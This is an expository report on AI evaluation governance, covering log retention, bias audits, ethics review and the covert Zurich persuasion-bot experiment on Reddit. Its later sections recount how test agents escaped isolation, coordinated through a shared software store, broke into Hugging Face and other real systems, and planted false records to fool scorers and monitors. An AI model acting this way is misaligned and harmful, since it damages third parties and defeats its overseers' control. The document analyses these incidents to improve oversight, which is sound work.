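To honour a deletion request, the developer has to find every copy of the conversation. Each test item should have an identifier that leads back to the original conversation. The key to these identifiers should be stored separately, since anyone with both the items and the key could undo the de-identification. The developer can delete the text and keep the verdict. Losing 2,000 conversations at random would hardly change the failure rate, but nobody could recheck their verdicts.

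A court can override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT records that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to preserve new records lasted until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give its opponents 20 million de-identified conversations. Developers should be careful about promising users that deleted conversations are permanently erased.

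### Sensitive personal traits

An evaluator can't tell whether a hiring tool treats Black applicants worse without knowing which applicants are Black. Many employers don't record this, so auditors sometimes guess from names or postcodes, and wrong guesses hide discrimination. Suppose a tool passes 30% of one group and 20% of another of the same size, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If the auditor assigns a fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates become 28% and 22%, and the ratio rises to 0.79, just below the usual warning line of 0.80.

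Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document where their training, validation and test data came from and how they prepared it. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or rights, and take suitable measures against those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If a provider builds a system without training a model, these rules apply only to the test data. The rules don't apply yet, and neither do the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

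The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other traits. As first adopted, Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions are demanding:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse, controls and records access, and uses strong security such as pseudonyms.
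- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to AI systems and models outside the high-risk group, so a chatbot's developer can use it too. The use of the data must still be strictly necessary. Even with permission, developers and deployers may still be unable to collect all the data they need. Applicants may refuse to state their religion, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

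The ban on sharing also makes independent checks harder. An outside auditor can't take a copy of the applicants' ethnicity data, so it may have to send its analysis code to the provider and receive only the totals for each group. The auditor would then need assurance that the provider ran the code on the complete data. Totals for very small groups also need care, because a pass rate of 0% for a group of two reveals both people's results.

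### Keeping and checking evaluation logs

In its August 2026 search, Anthropic found an incident from January. A developer that deleted its evaluation logs after six months, the minimum the AI Act sets for deployers' operating logs, would no longer have had the logs from January. Storage space is rarely a good reason to delete text logs, since 100,000 conversations of 10,000 characters each take up about one gigabyte.

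The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, including test logs, for ten years after they put the system on the market. If a test used real conversations, the provider may have to reconcile this requirement with users' requests for deletion. Storing the conversations separately from the scores and settings makes that easier.

Outsiders also need to know that nobody edited the log later. A developer can make changes visible by linking the entries with hashes, the short codes that evaluators can use to preregister a plan. If H is the hash function, eᵢ is entry number i and cᵢ is the code after that entry, then:

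cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(eᵢ))

In a hash-chained log, each entry is hashed together with the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes its hash and every later one. If the developer gives the final hash to an outsider on the day of the test, the hash recomputed from an altered log will not match the outsider's copy. The developer can still delete a user's words and keep only that entry's hash, which leaves the chain intact. Somebody could guess a short entry by hashing likely texts until one matched, so the developer should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete the number with the text.

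The chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start or a run that the developer never mentioned. A developer could run a test five times and hand over a flawless log of only the best run. Registering each run with an outside party before it begins would make this harder.

Access to a log can range from publishing all of it to letting a few people read it on the developer's computers during a visit. A visit protects users and test items better but depends on the developer's cooperation. For agents, Wang and colleagues want auditors to see the search queries, web addresses and pages visited, because the final reply may not show that the agent found a leaked answer.

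Redacting a log protects privacy and safety, but it can easily stop outsiders from checking important results. Suppose a log of 100,000 conversations contains 35 dangerous answers, and the developer redacts 500 conversations for privacy or safety. That is only 0.5% of the log, but if it includes 30 of the 35 dangerous answers, an outsider can no longer verify how many there were. The developer should give a reason for each redaction and report how many failures the redacted part contains. Someone with suitable clearance could then read a sample of the originals.

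### Secrecy and reproducibility

Some evaluators avoid permanent secrecy by using each question once. First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten mathematics research problems between 2 and 5 October, then published the problems, solutions, referee reports, costs and system logs on 14 October, so anyone can now check the grading. But thirty experts had to meet to grade the ten problems, and with so few problems, the gap between the leader's nine correct answers and another system's seven could easily be luck.

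*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, so there is no answer key to steal. A proof checker verifies the solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other AIs solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that this doesn't remove contamination altogether, because much of a solution may already exist in the literature. Once somebody publishes a proof, later models can also learn it. This approach would not work for tests involving nerve agents or private conversations.

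Governments keep some evaluation rules secret, as well as the tests. In early August 2026 the US administration introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release, but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text, the names of participants and the framework's legal authority, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's complaint that officials are deciding, with no oversight from Congress or the public, which models companies can release. The government soon sent 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

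On 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index, which describes each record without revealing its contents:

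| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged communications |
| Draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

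The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part for release. The case for withholding the 28 messages is plausible, since they draw on confidential customer lists, but the case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. Contamination can't be the reason unless the seven pages contain test questions. Companies that take part presumably know what they have agreed to, so secrecy would keep the rules only from the public and from researchers who might find faults in them.

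The framework could still contain details that would help a foreign government, such as which abilities worry officials most, but officials could probably black out those passages and publish who decides, what evidence companies submit and whether they can refuse. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November. A judge can settle such a dispute by reading the seven pages in private and ordering the government to release whatever it has no good reason to withhold.

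## Ethical review where people take part or are affected

An ethics board can stop a study before it starts, whereas rules on access and deletion protect people's words after a company has collected them. These boards grew out of medical research, and much automated evaluation takes place without their review.

### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama to see how the disease developed. It misled them about their illness and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. The study ended after a press report, and in 1974 Congress required institutions with federal health funding to have ethics boards review research on people. In the Belmont Report (1979), a national commission set out the principles that researchers should respect people's choices, keep risks in proportion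 to benefits, and distribute the burdens of research fairly.

In 1991, US federal agencies adopted shared regulations called the Common Rule. Under the rule, an institutional review board needs at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Researchers must get approval before changing a study, unless the change is needed to protect participants from immediate danger.

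Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting or intervening with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates. Information is identifiable, as NIST explains, only if the researcher knows or can readily find out whose it is. The work must also be research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. Applied to AI evaluation, the definition gives roughly these results:

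| Activity | Human subjects? |
|---|---|
| Annotators score a chatbot's answers | Usually not, since the information is about the chatbot |
| Researchers study why annotators disagree | Usually yes |
| A model answers old conversations, and the researchers can't readily identify the users | Usually not |
| A model answers old private conversations with names attached | Yes |
| Volunteers attempt a task with or without a model's help | Yes |

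Kaushik, Lipton and London, who studied the status of crowd workers in machine learning, pointed out a loophole in ethical review. One team can collect data from annotators and release it without names, and a second team can then use that data to study the annotators' behaviour, without either team needing a full review.

The other large gap is privately funded research. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts or funds, and to institutions that promise to follow it. NIST has given a written assurance that it will follow the rule, and its board reviews all NIST research that involves people or identifiable data about them, according to NIST's *Institutional Review Board (IRB)*. A company that funds its own research generally has no such duty, although Maryland applies the rule to all research on people, regardless of who funds it.

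These gaps can leave even large experiments unreviewed. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without asking them, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether their own posts changed. Cornell University's board decided that it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had only worked with the results.

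### Annotators, red-teamers, users and bystanders

Annotators supply the labels that developers use to check a judge or train a filter. In January 2023, TIME reported that the outsourcing company Sama had paid workers in Kenya between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, which wanted a filter for such text. Workers said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. All four workers TIME interviewed described lasting mental harm, though four interviews can't establish how common the harm was. A board that applied the Common Rule would probably not have considered any of these workers human subjects.

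Their employers could still apply the standards that boards use. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), a guide for researchers applying to its arts and social sciences committee, calls for a living wage for crowd workers. It also calls for helpline details or a clinical team when a study includes questions about severe distress.

Measuring a judge's errors precisely can make the annotators' work worse, because they have to read far more failures than a random sample would contain. If two people must read each of 250 known failures, the developer could divide the work among ten readers, so that each reads 50 instead of 250. The developer should also let annotators refuse a topic without losing pay.

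Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, choose what to ask but can't fully control how it responds. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 on 38,961 attacks by 324 crowd workers. The researchers warned workers about the content and let them pick topics they could tolerate. A survey suggested that workers mostly enjoyed the task. About 50 people carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. People who found the task upsetting could stop, so the survey's positive average is weak evidence of how the heaviest exposure affects someone who needs the income.

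Users may never learn that they contributed to a test, as with the ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues used. Academic researchers often don't ask people before studying their online posts either. A 2021 study found that only 13.9% of the Reddit-based studies it examined mentioned a term such as "institutional review board", according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*. Some of the others may have sought approval without mentioning it. Even if a company can legally use the data, a board could consider whether that use would surprise users, and could ask a small panel of them before the test.

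A faulty test can also harm people whose words it doesn't include. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as tweets by others. The classifiers had learned from annotators' labels, and annotators who knew that a tweet was in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A developer that validated an automated judge against the original labels would reward it for making the same mistake. Better instructions for annotators might have prevented much of this bias, but a review board that only protects participants has no reason to ask about those instructions.

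### Participants in uplift studies

In January 2024, OpenAI published an uplift study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. It randomly assigned participants to work on tasks related to making a biological threat using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

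When a study tests how well people can plan an attack, the main danger is to outsiders, because participants may leave knowing more about weapons. Participants face risks too, since a leaked record of doing well could damage their careers. Consent is difficult because fully explaining the aim might change how hard people try or reveal which steps matter most. Researchers can screen participants, split the work so that no one sees the whole process, store names separately from scores, and agree in advance on what progress would make them stop the study.

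Other uplift studies pose much less risk. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without, and found that the developers took 19% longer with AI. A study like this needs fair pay and confidentiality, but far fewer precautions than a weapons study.

NIST published its draft guidance on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026, and it has some experience to draw on. A presentation on its research (NIST, 2024) listed a study of whether people understand the information sheet for field tests in ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. The same presentation cites an article by NIST staff on what AI researchers can learn from past abuses of human subjects. Every uplift study could test its own information sheet with little effort. If ten people like the intended participants read the sheet and four can't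 say what will happen to their data, the researchers should rewrite it. Commenters could ask NIST to include that check in the final guidance, along with stopping rules and limits on who can see individual scores.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-documented failure of ethical review in this area involved no weapons and no laboratory. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who is persuaded awards the other person a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich replied to 1,061 posts with AI-written comments, using accounts that posed as ordinary users. They described the results in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

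| Random group | What the model used | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community style | The post, after training on comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comparison | – | 3% | 2–3% |

Another model guessed the personal details from the author's last 100 posts and comments. For each post, the models wrote 16 replies and an LLM judge chose one through a knockout tournament of 15 comparisons. The judge made nearly 16,000 comparisons in total to decide what people would read, though a researcher also checked the comments for harmful content.

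The draft's comparison with humans has weaknesses. The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because users had deleted them, and if people deleted posts more often when the reply failed to persuade them, the success rates are too high. A delta also doesn't show that a person's view stayed changed. The personalised replies did barely better than the generic ones, so the most intrusive part of the experiment produced no clear gain.

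The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024, when it was submitted with three other studies, none of which used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, the university told 404 Media for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was good but not binding.

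The researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and did not tell users about the experiment while it was running. Their bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers had also switched from the values-based arguments in their original plan to personalised ones without going back to the committee. The researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics. The Decoder reported that the bots posted 1,783 comments in total.

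The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators filed a complaint and informed users in April. The committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. After the public outcry, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before experiments.

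It was unclear who had been responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. The researchers still cited the committee's approval number when they wrote to the moderators, even though the lead researcher no longer had the job that gave the university some control over the work.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst set out four conditions under which a committee could have justified the missing consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, the knowledge must be worth it, and researchers must tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission. A bot that poses as a trauma therapist probably fails the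 first condition, though Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen it.

The second condition is harder to judge. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum. That exposes nobody to a bot, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who agree to argue with either a person or a machine without knowing which. Volunteers may be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the result would be less realistic. That seems acceptable, especially as the damage may extend beyond the people who received a reply. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose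 if they didn't.

### Review of risks to society

Gilbert is worried about harm to a community, which US boards have limited room to consider. Under the Common Rule, they should not count as risks the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. This keeps boards from blocking research because they dislike its political implications. It also means that a board can properly approve an uplift study that treats its participants well without considering what others might do with the results.

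Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers some of what boards leave out. Researchers who apply to participating grant programmes must describe how their project could harm society or particular groups and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines comments, sometimes over several rounds, and the researchers get no money until they complete the process. Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. In a survey, 58% of the 26 researchers who answered the question felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. With so few answers, the true share who felt influenced could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. The researchers were judging their own projects and there was no comparison group, so the survey doesn't show that the projects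 did less harm.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviews ethics after the research is done. In 2020 it began to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and the next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. Reviewers can flag a paper for specialists in ethics, who advise the organisers. In 2020 the organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. That number doesn't include any authors who changed or abandoned a project because they expected the review. But by the time a paper arrives, annotators have read the disturbing text and users have encountered the bots, so rejection can only discourage later teams. Review at the start of a project, as at Stanford, is therefore better for evaluations.

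The tested model may also warrant ethical concern. Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that gives any weight to a model's own interests, although it says it doesn't know whether its models have interests that matter morally. In 2025 it published a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 that examined the model's task preferences and signs of apparent distress. That year it also let some models end persistently abusive conversations. These steps take few resources, which makes them easier to defend under such uncertainty. Anthropic has not announced a board that could refuse a test for the model's sake.

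### How to approve a class of tests

A developer that runs 2,000 evaluations a year can't send each one to a committee that meets six times a year, because the committee would have to decide more than 300 cases at each meeting. The committee could instead approve a class of tests. For the running example, the class might be text-only tests that use old conversations from adults who allow this use, with names removed, and that have a model as judge and no more than ten trained readers. Any test within those limits could start immediately.

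The University of Zurich already has a version of this. Its *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025) allows group applications for up to four years, even for studies that aren't fully planned. Researchers must return to the committee only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", which they check themselves. The Reddit researchers had referred to a provision for group applications when they answered the moderators.

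This trigger has a serious weakness because it can miss risky changes to a study that already has "yes" answers. The 2026 checklist, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit*, includes questions about whether people will take part without knowing it and whether researchers will deceive them. Both answers would have been "yes" for the Reddit experiment from the start. A later switch to personal profiling might not have turned any other answer into a "yes", so the riskiest change could have passed without review. Another question covers possible conflicts with a platform's norms, but the original plan probably conflicted with those already.

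Triggers for AI tests should therefore name specific changes:

| Change | Reason for fresh review |
|---|---|
| The test reaches people who don't know about it | Reading old data has become an experiment |
| New source of data, or a sensitive topic | Users may not expect this use |
| A model starts to infer personal traits | It creates private information that users never gave |
| Readers will see far more disturbing text | The original limits on exposure no longer protect them |
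| The model gets tools that reach real systems | Strangers could suffer damage, and the test also needs safety approval |
| The responsible person leaves, or somebody complains | The board needs to know who will answer for the test |

Researchers shouldn't be the only ones who check that tests stay within their approved limits. Software could compare each run's settings with those limits and block any run that falls outside them. If triggers sent 3% of the 2,000 tests back to the board, it would see ten per meeting. The board could also audit 100 of the year's tests at random. If 2% of all tests had broken the terms, the audit would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. Models change every few months, so four years is too long for an approval to last, and one year would be more sensible. *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, includes human subjects and ethics in what to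 report about a test's design. A developer could put the approval number and its limits there.

### Delay, expertise and empty formality

Ethical review can be slow, and developers may object to the delay. The Zurich committee meets about every two months and closes applications two weeks before each meeting, so an applicant who just misses a deadline waits about ten weeks for the committee to consider the application. A developer could finish and release a model in that time. Class approval removes the wait for routine tests, and US boards already let a single experienced member approve some kinds of low-risk research. Neither helps a developer who plans a new and risky experiment on people, but a delay of some weeks is easiest to justify for such experiments.

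Boards may also lack the technical skill to foresee what a test will do. Hurst's admission supports this objection, though the Zurich committee needed no expertise in language models to see that the study was unusually difficult. A board can add a member who builds evaluations and ask for sample outputs as well as a plan. If 5% of the Reddit comments had used an invented trauma, a sample of 50 drafts would have had a 92% chance of containing at least one, and anybody on the committee could have recognised the problem from it.

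The most serious objection is that review becomes a formality. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of US review boards. The studies showed that boards differed in how they applied the rules and how long they took, but offered little evidence on how well the boards protected participants. The Zurich committee's approval may even have made things worse, because the researchers could cite it while ignoring the advice that came with it.

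Binding conditions would fix part of this. A developer's board would also need the power to stop a test that management wants, much as bank validators need the authority to challenge a model. Otherwise, the board would mostly help the company defend itself when users complain. Review by a board with this power is probably worthwhile for uplift studies on weapons and for any experiment on unsuspecting users, where a single bad decision can affect hundreds of people. Reviewing every routine test as well would leave the board less time for these cases.

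## Approval before agents are tested, and outside checks on evaluators

Ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, but in 2026, tests of how well AI agents could break into computers led to the agents harming companies that were not part of the tests. The evaluators had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolation to keep the agents away from real systems.

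### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a secret code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They could fetch software only from an internal store. But the agents shared this store, which had its own internet connection, and they used the store to leave each other messages and then to get online.

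The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere. At Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

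OpenAI's two accounts show how many chances it had to stop this:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first request for help from other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use the message board and reach the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; the on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff take the software store offline |
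| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, although another team had seen it in May. Similarly, the department that ran Robodebt apparently never received the legal advice against the scheme. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some signals could have prompted an earlier response.

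Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not at first know which model had caused them. Hugging Face and OpenAI linked the events to an OpenAI model by comparing records. OpenAI had found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's software store.

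Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every task. But they had read that the test's scorer also checked how an agent found the code, and the logs show that they most often joined the attack to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

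In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had planted false records by making the system appear to run one command while it ran another. The cases the investigators saw were easy to spot, but a hash chain would not have exposed them, so evaluators need a second record that the agent can't influence, such as network traffic.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Isolation failed in much simpler ways in Anthropic's incidents. All the tests were built by one outside partner, which Anthropic named in July as the security company Irregular. Each prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

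| Model | What it did | What Anthropic concluded from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Ignored strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
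| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Misread its own checks, then stopped when it realised that the systems were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task | No in-depth analysis yet |

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. They could not have done this with only the scores and a summary. Mythos 5 carried on until the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

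Six of the roughly 141,000 runs that Anthropic initially checked, or about 1 in 23,500, caused the first three incidents. A small trial run would probably have missed failures this rare, so checking the isolation directly is much more informative.

### OpenAI's new controls and California's lawsuit

In September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a process for staff to report such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Its broader response, *Managing frontier AI risk*, came on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually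 attack this isolation to find weaknesses.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new halt system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. It can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and does so by default if the halt system itself fails. This is a real improvement, but the 35 seconds start only when a person decides to stop the job or an automatic rule triggers a stop. More than three weeks passed between the June alert and the final halt to ExploitGym. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because it doesn't depend on an on-call employee recognising that a strange alert is serious.

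OpenAI also wants safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success at tasks). OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard. A safety case for ExploitGym in June would presumably have stated that agents could not communicate. The team that had seen the message board could have shown that this was false, but only if it had read the document.

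The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The May observation and the June alert will probably matter in deciding whether the attack was foreseeable. The case might discourage other developers from publishing such candid timelines unless the law requires them to.

### What an approval should settle before a run

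The five incidents suggest six questions that somebody should answer before an agent with tools starts a test:

| Question | What went wrong | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the internet, even through another service? | A misconfiguration at Anthropic's partner; a shared software store at OpenAI | An automatic check before every run, and regular attacks on the isolation from inside |
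| Which outside parties could it affect? | Anthropic's prompts set no limits on targets | A list of permitted targets, with invented names checked against real companies |
| Who can stop it? | OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue | A named person outside the test team, and an automatic stop on any outside contact |
| Who or what is watching? | OpenAI took a week to discover the break-in | Live monitoring of both the network and the agent's reasoning |
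| Whom will the evaluator notify, and when? | Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing the source | Contacts chosen in advance and a deadline in hours |
| Can the agent give up? | Agents persisted with tasks that they couldn't solve | A way to end the task, and no tasks known to be impossible |

A script that tried to open a web page from inside the test would have exposed the fault at Anthropic's partner within seconds. The same script might have found nothing at OpenAI, because the agents there had to create their own route out. Finding such a route would have required a person or another model to try as hard as the agents did to break the isolation.

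Monitoring a model's reasoning isn't enough either. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its old transcripts, those that reviewed reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's arguments that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that flags any traffic to an address outside the test can't be misled by the model's arguments, because it checks only where the traffic goes.

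Evaluators can object that strict limits make a test less realistic, and some tests do need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in an incident the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Approval for such a test should require stronger monitoring and tighter limits on targets, because the agent is not isolated.

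Evaluators also switch off safeguards because they learn little about a model's ability if it refuses to attack anything. But they may not need to remove every safeguard. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Evaluators could check whether keeping these lowers the score. They would still need isolation, because a hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

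Whoever approves the run should not report to the team that wants the result, for the same reason that banks separate model validators from model developers. An AI developer could require this approval only for agents that run code.

### Incident reports to the state

A developer's own approval process does little for outsiders if the developer can keep its failures private. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

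The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from loss of control or from stolen models, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it probably depends on that last category, and a lawyer could argue either side. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. A simpler rule would require developers to report any unauthorised access to somebody else's computer, whether or not they plan to release the model.

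Short deadlines also achieve little if the developer doesn't understand what it has seen. A 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have given OpenAI until 23 July, ten days after the break-in ended. Counted from the June alert, the deadline would have expired on 30 June, well before the break-in. But nobody outside OpenAI had suffered serious harm by then, so a rule triggered by such harm would not have applied. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason.

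METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such a log could have linked the May observation to the June alert, and it would let outside assessors choose cases themselves.

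### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This seems right, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack. In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to give outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

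Anthropic announced its arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope for each |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
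| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

The four groups at OpenAI have different jobs. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will spend four months looking at how models are trained, evaluated and used by staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. That makes Transluce's pilot the closest of these arrangements to an outside check on automated evaluation.

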